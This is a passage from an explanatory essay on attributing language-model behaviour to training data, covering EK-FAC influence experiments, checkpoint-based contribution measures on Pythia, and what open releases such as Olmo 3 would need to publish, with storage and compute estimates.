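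| Whether a pronoun should be reflexive | 77.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives in sentences like "It's herself who…" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for every phenomenon in every model. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting one phenomenon's influential sentences lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by a median of only 0.3. So EK-FAC scores from a single set of weights can identify groups of sentences that matter when a small language model trains from scratch.

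One of the largest drops left accuracy at 6.3%, far worse than guessing, so that model had come to prefer the wrong sentence in nearly every pair rather than simply losing its knowledge of the construction. The ranking selects sentences that push the model towards the correct answer, and deleting thousands of them leaves in place the sentences that push the other way. Where the original preference was weak, this may be enough to reverse it. Across the 15 phenomena, drops did tend to be larger where the original model was less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Dai and colleagues also warn that the deletions may shift the model's preferences on their templated test sentences without changing its general grasp of the grammar.

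As Dai and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't test whether the scores predict the size of an effect. It gives only weak evidence about the ordering within the deleted group. For two phenomena, they also deleted just the top 20,000 sentences, a third of the group, and this produced about 60% of the extra damage. That could be because the highest-ranked sentences mattered most, or because the damage levels off as more sentences are deleted.

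Their scores also differ from ordinary influence scores, because they adjusted for the size of each sentence's gradient:

$$r_i=\frac{q^\top B\,g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top B\,g_i}}$$

Here *q* is the query gradient, *g_i* is the sentence's gradient and *B* is EK-FAC's approximation to the inverse curvature. If two sentences have gradients in the same direction but one is ten times as large, the ordinary influence function predicts ten times the effect from deleting it, while the adjusted score is the same for both. The adjustment stops a few sentences with huge gradients from filling the top of the list, but it discards the gradient's size, which is needed to predict the effect of retraining without a sentence.

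Each model trained for 40 epochs, but Dai and colleagues computed the scores where the validation loss was lowest, between epochs 14 and 17. The learning rate was then still around 60% of its starting value, so the weights were far from settled. Dai and colleagues evaluated the retrained models at the same epoch, and when they checked again after all 40 epochs, the extra damage was almost the same, with a median of 12.4 points. The chosen sentences therefore still mattered much later in the run, which suggests that these scores don't depend much on the exact checkpoint. However, Dai and colleagues didn't score the sentences again at epoch 40, so the rankings could still differ.

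Training also used every sentence in every epoch, which favours scores computed on the final weights. Large language models often train on most documents only once, so EK-FAC's success here is weaker evidence about them than the size of the drops suggests.

### Measuring progress towards the final weights

The closest thing to a trajectory-wide comparison in pretraining is Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They did not use EK-FAC or score examples for a query. They asked how far each update moved the model towards its own final weights θ_T:

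$$\mathrm{Cont}(\mathcal{B}_t)=\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The contribution of a batch is positive if the update reduced the squared distance and negative if it increased it. To divide this among the examples in the batch, let *u* be the part of the update that came from one example. Its contribution is

$$\mathrm{Cont}(z)=2\,u^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-u^\top(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

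In the toy model that stops at 2.63 after three updates, the first update moves the weight from 0 to 1.5 and reduces the squared distance to the final weight by 5.63. Flat C supplies two thirds of the push, so it gets two thirds of the credit, 3.75. In the third update, flat A pulls the weight down slightly while the other two raise it, so A's contribution is just below zero. The calculation doesn't use the query flat, so an example gets credit for moving the model towards its final weight, whether or not that improved the behaviour an auditor is asking about.

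Computing this exactly requires the weights at every update. Nishida and colleagues instead used the 154 public checkpoints of each Pythia model. They treated every example trained on between two checkpoints as though it had been trained on at the earlier one, and replaced the single update in the last term with the total change in weights from that checkpoint to the next.

To test this shortcut, they reran three stretches of Pythia-70M's training and saved the weights at every step. The rank correlation between the checkpoint estimates and the exact contributions was 0.59 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000, and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. Early in training, the weights change more between checkpoints, so a checkpoint is a poorer substitute for the actual weights.

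For this measure, sparse checkpoints can replace most of the missing trajectory late in training but considerably less early on. The result covers one small model, does not cover query-specific scores, and tests only the checkpoint shortcut. Both the exact and the approximate version divide an update among its examples as if the model were trained with SGD, but the Pythia models were trained with an adaptive optimizer. Deng and colleagues showed that this mismatch can badly distort other scores. Comparing the two versions can't reveal the error because both share it.

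### The choice of reference endpoint

Nishida and colleagues also used an earlier checkpoint as the reference instead of the final weights. On Pythia-1.4B, they recalculated contributions in five stretches of training, starting at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000, and compared the results with the original scores, which used step 143,000. The last column is a count from those starting points.

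| Reference checkpoint | Average rank correlation | Overlap of top 5% | Stretches that come after the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.55 | 6% | 4 of 5 |
| 70,000 | −0.17 | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| 120,000 | 0.57 | 68% | 1 of 5 |
| 140,000 | 1.00 | 97% | 0 of 5 |

Moving the endpoint back by 3,000 steps barely changes the ranking, while moving it back much further seems to overturn it. But the last column suggests that much of the larger change comes from how the test works. For updates after the reference checkpoint, the measure scores an example by whether it moved the model towards a point it had already passed, so examples that moved the model further along its training path get low scores. In the toy model, the second update contributes 1.13 when the reference is the final weight, but −0.56 when the reference is the weight after the first update.

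If the ranking stayed the same for stretches before the reference and reversed completely for stretches after it, the average correlations would be −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, very close to the measured ones. This explanation remains a guess, because Nishida and colleagues report only averages. The overlaps are somewhat lower than it would predict, which suggests that the very top of the ranking changes even when the reference comes later. Whether or not this explanation is right, the low correlations are poor evidence that influence scores from different checkpoints disagree, because an influence function evaluates gradients at the checkpoint, whereas this measure uses the checkpoint as a destination.

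For the same reason, the measure can't be usefully adapted for someone who has only the final weights, where the remaining distance is zero.

### Different trajectory scores, different answers

Across 18 Pythia runs that varied in size and random seed, Nishida and colleagues found that the most influential kinds of text changed during training. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, literature was relatively prominent among the top contributors early on, and science and computing text became more prominent later. In the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million weights, science and computing text instead made up a growing share of the lowest contributors towards the end. No single trend in the top contributors held across all six sizes. There is therefore stronger evidence that influence changes during pretraining than that subjects become influential in any particular order. A change in influence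 is also consistent with the token-level changes that Lee and colleagues measured in Pythia.

They then scored the same training examples with a TracIn-style product of gradients, this time using as the target the model's loss on unseen text from one of four subjects: literature, science, computing or hobbies. The results depended strongly on the target. Early in training, text on the target subject was overrepresented among the top-scoring examples, especially when the target was science. When the target was literature or hobbies, science and computing text was overrepresented among the lowest-scoring examples. The shift from literature to science did not appear consistently.

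Both sets of scores came from the same checkpoints of the same model, so access to the training run isn't enough to determine which examples mattered. A developer also has to choose which outcome to measure their influence on. Explaining a particular answer requires a score for that query, and a score for general progress towards the final weights is a poor substitute. A direct comparison with EK-FAC would have to use query-specific trajectory scores, such as those from SOURCE.

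### Why success by one standard doesn't carry over

BM25 is the clearest example of a method that finds relevant sentences well but not those whose removal changes the retrained model. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, it found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, since it only has to match a word such as "himself". In Dai and colleagues' experiment, deleting the sentences BM25 ranked highest barely changed accuracy on whether a pronoun should be reflexive. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Dai and colleagues had first excluded sentences with the construction itself. But even sentences with the construction can matter less than expected. For verbs separated from their subject by a relative clause, deleting a random 87% of the sentences with that construction lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 69.1%, while deleting the same number of influential sentences without it lowered accuracy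 to 64.2%.

A method can also predict the effects of retraining while finding little relevant text. For 14 of Dai and colleagues' 15 phenomena, fewer than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon. Judged by relevance alone, most of the list would be mistakes, yet deleting such influential sentences clearly harmed the model. This makes it more plausible that some apparent failures in fact tracing are documents that taught the model something indirectly, but none of these studies tested this by deleting those documents.

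Two methods can be similarly good at finding relevant text and still rank it differently. Sindlinger and colleagues computed scores from the same weights in several ways, including a version of Grosse and colleagues' method that compresses the query gradients and processes them in batches. On 16 queries per construction, this version's rank correlations with the other versions were only 0.20 to 0.75 among sentences with the property. Yet the share of relevant sentences in its top ten was always within 6 percentage points of the best version's. When the corpus contains plenty of relevant sentences, many different orderings can put them at the top.

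The gap between predicting retraining and matching trajectory scores is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two lists of scores have correlations *r_a* and *r_b* with the true effects of deletion. Their correlation with each other, *r_ab*, can lie anywhere in this range:

$$r_a r_b-\sqrt{(1-r_a^2)(1-r_b^2)}\ \le\ r_{ab}\ \le\ r_a r_b+\sqrt{(1-r_a^2)(1-r_b^2)}$$

If a final-weights method and a trajectory-based method each produce a list that has a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects of retraining, which is respectable for a neural network, the two lists could have a correlation with each other of anything from −0.68 to 1. The methods could therefore be equally good at predicting retraining and still name different documents. Agreement between the lists is also a weak guarantee that they are similarly accurate. If they have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and one has a correlation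 of 0.4 with the true effects, the other's correlation with the true effects could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76.

Influence functions computed on the final weights and attribution that uses the training run can list the same training examples and both be wrong. When the lists differ, the one based on the training run isn't necessarily more accurate.

One experiment could apply all three standards to the same model. Researchers would save checkpoints while training a small language model, score the same sentences with EK-FAC on the final weights and with SOURCE across the checkpoints, and then retrain without each method's highest-ranked sentences. Judging by the computing times Dai and colleagues report, this is feasible for a model with 67 million weights. Their median training run took 23 hours on one H100 processor, and all 275 runs took about 5,700 hours. Fitting EK-FAC and scoring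 the corpus for all five models took 190 hours on smaller processors, so at this size retraining would take most of the computing time.

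## How much of the training run would a developer have to release?

A developer can publish anything from the final weights alone to a record complete enough to repeat the run. Each row below adds to the one above it.

| Release | Methods it permits | Question an outsider can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Influence scores for text the outsider already has | Would the present model respond to this text? |
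| Corpus | EK-FAC, ASTRA, LoRIF, further training | Which training examples is the finished model sensitive to? |
| Learning rates, number of updates, optimizer settings | The same, with damping matched to the run | The same, allowing for how long the model trained |
| A checkpoint at each stage boundary, and a list of each stage's data | SOURCE with one segment per stage, rerunning a late stage | How much of a document's effect survived later stages? |
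| A handful of checkpoints within stages | SOURCE with several segments, TracIn | How much did the example matter, on average, in one part of training? |
| Data order, optimizer states, code and seeds | Exact unrolling, AdamW-influence, MAGIC (if training was smooth), repeating the run without a document | What did this document do in this run? |

Someone with only the weights would have to estimate the curvature from public text that resembles the training corpus. They also couldn't tell whether the developer had trained on the text they were scoring. For most downloadable models, outsiders get only the weights.

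### Storage for a model with 7 billion weights

One example is Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, the first stage of training used 5.93 trillion tokens. The second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens with a large share of code, mathematics and question answering. The third used 50 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle.

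The estimates below assume 4 million tokens per update and 8,192 per sequence, so the first stage has about 1.48 million updates and 724 million sequences. A published weight takes 2 bytes, while a full training state takes 12 bytes per weight, 4 for the weight and 4 for each of AdamW's two running averages.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate at every update | 1.48 million × 4 bytes | 6 megabytes |
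| Data order | 724 million × 8 bytes | 6 gigabytes |
| Final weights | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 gigabytes |
| Weights at the end of all three stages | 3 × 14 gigabytes | 42 gigabytes |
| AdamW's final running averages | 7 billion × 8 bytes | 56 gigabytes |
| Six checkpoints | 6 × 14 gigabytes | 84 gigabytes |
| Weights every 1,000 updates | 1,480 × 14 gigabytes | 21 terabytes |
| Corpus, stored as token numbers | 5.93 trillion × 4 bytes | 24 terabytes |
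| Full training state every 1,000 updates | 1,480 × 84 gigabytes | 124 terabytes |
| Full training state at every update | 1.48 million × 84 gigabytes | 124,000 terabytes |

The corpus takes up more space than 1,480 checkpoints, so storage is a weak reason for a developer to publish the corpus but not the checkpoints. Storing 21 terabytes would cost about $400 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. Ai2 already works at this scale. The code repository for *OLMo*, its previous generation of models, links to checkpoints from at least every 1,000 training steps.

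Only the last row of the table is infeasible to store, and nobody needs to store it. If the developer saves a full state every 1,000 updates, one can restart from the nearest earlier save and recompute the states in between.

### Computing cost

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage of training the 32-billion-weight model took 9.5 days on 512 H100 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 processor-hours in total. If processor time scales with the number of weights times the number of tokens, the same stage for the 7-billion-weight model takes about 230,000 processor-hours, or $460,000 at the paper's assumed price of $2 an hour.

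A gradient for every document costs about as much as one pass of training, which gives rough prices for attribution:

| Method | Scoring the whole corpus | Scoring a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function at the final weights | $460,000 | $4,600 |
| SOURCE, one checkpoint per stage | $460,000 | $4,600 |
| SOURCE, six checkpoints in the first stage | $2.8 million | $28,000 |
| MAGIC, one query | $1.4 to $2.3 million | The same |

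These figures exclude fitting the curvature, which needs only a sample of text. The first three methods can also share computation across many queries. A smaller sample of documents doesn't reduce MAGIC's computation, because it replays the whole run however few documents the auditor cares about.

SOURCE with one checkpoint per stage takes little more compute than an influence function because, as Bae and colleagues point out, it needs a document's gradients only at checkpoints from that document's segment. The extra compute goes mainly to fitting the curvature again for the additional checkpoints.

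### The additions that buy most

The learning rates and the number of updates take up a few megabytes at most, and they determine the damping. Suppose AdamW's learning rate averages 0.0001 over 1.48 million updates. The rates then add up to 148, so by the SOURCE formula the damping on each weight should be the typical size of its gradients divided by 148. Someone who guessed the run was a tenth as long would use ten times the correct damping.

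The typical gradient sizes come from AdamW's running average of squared gradients, so the final optimizer state is also useful to someone with no earlier checkpoint. It's less essential than the schedule, because they could estimate these sizes by running batches of training text through the finished model.

The next items to release are the checkpoints at stage boundaries. For Olmo 3 7B, this means two 14-gigabyte files in addition to the final base weights. These checkpoints let SOURCE separate the stages, and they also make retraining affordable. Midtraining and the long-text stage used 2.5% of the tokens, so rerunning both from the end of the first stage would cost about $12,000, plus extra for the long sequences. An outsider could remove a set of midtraining documents, retrain, and measure the effect directly instead of relying on an attribution score. To match the original conditions,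 they might also need the optimizer state at the boundary.

Ai2 has published three checkpoints that come close to such an experiment. It started all three from the same point in pretraining, after 2 trillion tokens, and then trained each on a different midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens. Comparing them shows how changing the mix affects the model, but not which documents were responsible.

If a developer releases more checkpoints within a stage, many of them should come from early in training, where Nishida and colleagues found sparse checkpoints least reliable. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes a separate set of frequent early checkpoints for research on that period.

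Even an extensive release can be inadequate if it doesn't show how often each document was repeated in training. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the data pool, which is the cleaned source text, from the data mix, which is what the model saw and may contain some documents several times. Deleting a document that appears five times removes five updates' worth of training, but someone with only the pool wouldn't know that. Ai2 publishes both the pool and the mix.

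Ai2 also merged weights when training the 32B model. It ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, then later merged four checkpoints at the end of the long-text stage, so the final weights aren't the endpoint of any single run. If merging means taking a plain average, a document's effect on the merged model is the average of its effects on the branches, and exact unrolling needs a record of every branch. Ai2 did no merging for the 7B model.

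### What current open releases contain

| Release | Training data | Checkpoints | Code and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Public | 154 for each of 16 models | Tools to rebuild the exact order of the data |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | The mix and the source pool for each base-training stage, plus post-training datasets | All intermediate checkpoints and the final model of each stage | Training and data code, logs |
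| Apertus (2025) | Datasets documented and released | Intermediate checkpoints | Training code, data pipelines |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Described as transparent | Not mentioned in the announcement | Described as transparent |

*Pythia* gives the details for Pythia, and Ettinger and colleagues give those for Olmo 3. EPFL's *Apertus* lists the contents of the first release of Apertus, a Swiss model. The OSAI Index, which records the openness of models, also counts Apertus's base-model training data as released. In slides from May, Schlag (2026), the project's technical lead, again lists checkpoints among the open parts. In *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement of the July update, EPFL promises openness about data, code and the development process. The announcement doesn't mention checkpoints, which is weak evidence that there are none, since press releases leave out a lot.

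Olmo 3 and the first Apertus release therefore go well beyond what SOURCE needs. It is less certain that they allow full replay. Ai2's model card for the 7B model has the name of the training script and instructions for loading the checkpoint from any saved step, but nothing about optimizer states or data order. Ai2 probably has the states, because its training library can save them with the weights. Pythia is older and much smaller, but it remains attractive for trajectory work because anyone can find out which sequences went into each update.

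For the reinforcement learning stage, a developer would have to release the answers the model generated and the rewards they received, as well as the prompts. The model trains on its own answers, so the prompts are only part of the training data.

Formal definitions of openness don't closely match these needs. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) requires the training code, including the settings, and the model's parameters. It lists checkpoints from key stages and the final optimizer state as examples of what the parameters might include, but doesn't require them. It requires detailed information about the training data, but not the release of data that can't be shared. A model can therefore meet the definition even if outsiders have the learning-rate schedule but not the documents they would need to score. The *Model Openness Framework* (2024), by White, Haddad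 and colleagues, is closer to what attribution requires, because the most open of its three classes includes the training datasets, intermediate checkpoints and log files.

### Small models as stand-ins

An outsider with the corpus but no checkpoints can train a small model on the same data and keep a complete record of that run. By the same arithmetic as before, training a model with a billion weights on 150 billion tokens would cost about $1,700. Ai2 publishes a 150-billion-token sample of its pretraining mix for people with less compute. Others have trained smaller models on the Olmo 3 recipe, for example ArchSpace-Collection's *OLMo 3 3B Baseline* and *OLMo 3 1B Baseline*.

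This works only if data affects small and large models alike. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that the predictions of small and large language models generally change in similar ways when the training data changes. This result is useful for comparing whole datasets.

It's less reassuring for tracing one answer to particular documents. Grosse and colleagues saw influence shift from shared words to shared themes in larger models, so a proxy could easily identify the wrong documents. Nishida and colleagues cite related work on facts, in which the gap between the most influential passages and the passages that state the fact narrowed as models grew.

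A proxy model may also be unable to do the task being studied, in which case there is no behaviour to trace. Ettinger and colleagues had to develop special metrics for their small test models because such models can perform no better than chance on some tasks. A proxy still requires the corpus, so it can only replace the missing checkpoints.

### Rerunning an open recipe

For fine-tuning, a third party can also realistically repeat the run at full size. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* is a repository of 20 checkpoints from a rerun of one Olmo 3 fine-tuning stage, spaced closely at the start and further apart later. Its creators used another language model to judge their model against Ai2's, and report that the reproduction succeeded.

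The rerun scores similarly to Ai2's model on chat benchmarks, but it is a different model. It is a second sample of what the recipe can produce, so it is better evidence about what the fine-tuning data usually does than about why Ai2's model gave a particular answer. It helps that both models start from the same weights and so inherit the same pretraining.

Reruns can also expose mistakes in the documentation. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an account on a personal website, describes attempts to reproduce Pythia-2.8B-deduped, whose name indicates that duplicate documents were removed from its training corpus. The author concludes that the developers most likely trained it on the standard corpus, with the duplicates left in. I'd treat this as unconfirmed, but the method is sound in principle because published checkpoints give a rerun something to match. Nishida and colleagues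 used other sizes of Pythia, so this wouldn't affect their results. Gradient accumulation, the number of pieces into which the software splits each batch, was the most important setting for a close match. It appears in none of the attribution formulas, which is a good argument for publishing the whole configuration, not just the settings that seem relevant.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to ask

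The corpus is the hardest thing to release. A developer may be able to train on a text without having the right to redistribute it, and web text contains personal information. The choice of data is also a competitive advantage. Ettinger and colleagues built new datasets for every stage of Olmo 3 and credit those datasets for the model's results. The Apertus developers say that they took Swiss data protection and copyright law into account and still published their data, so the legal obstacles can sometimes be overcome, but a company that has already trained on unlicensed text can't easily do the same.

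These objections are much weaker against releasing checkpoints and schedules, where the serious worry is safety. Ai2 warns that users can easily prompt its base model to produce harmful content, as with any base model that lacks safety filtering. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, publishing the weights from just before safety training would give everyone the unguarded version. Those weights also mark one of the stage boundaries that attribution needs most. Releasing them adds no safety risk if the developer already publishes its base model, but a developer that keeps all its weights private has good reason to refuse.

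Researchers also need different materials for different purposes. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of reinforcement-learning studies on models with undisclosed data, in which meaningless rewards could appear to work as well as real ones because the model had already seen the test questions. Checking for that requires the corpus but no checkpoints. Ai2, quoted in InfoQ (2025), argues for going further because the final result alone lacks the context people need to modify and improve a model. This supports releasing checkpoints for further development, but gives little support for releasing them for attribution. For attribution, there is a strong case for releasing the schedule and the stage boundaries, but a weaker one for releasing a full public replay log of pretraining, because hardly anyone could afford to use it.

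Keeping the log costs little compared with the run itself, and nobody can recreate it afterwards if the details are lost. A developer that can't publish the log could let an auditor run the calculations on the developer's machines. The auditor would need to check that the files are genuine. They could start from one saved full training state, repeat the 1,000 updates leading to the next using the recorded batches, and check that the result is close to the saved state, allowing for rounding differences between machines. For the 7B model, repeating 1,000 updates would cost about $300.
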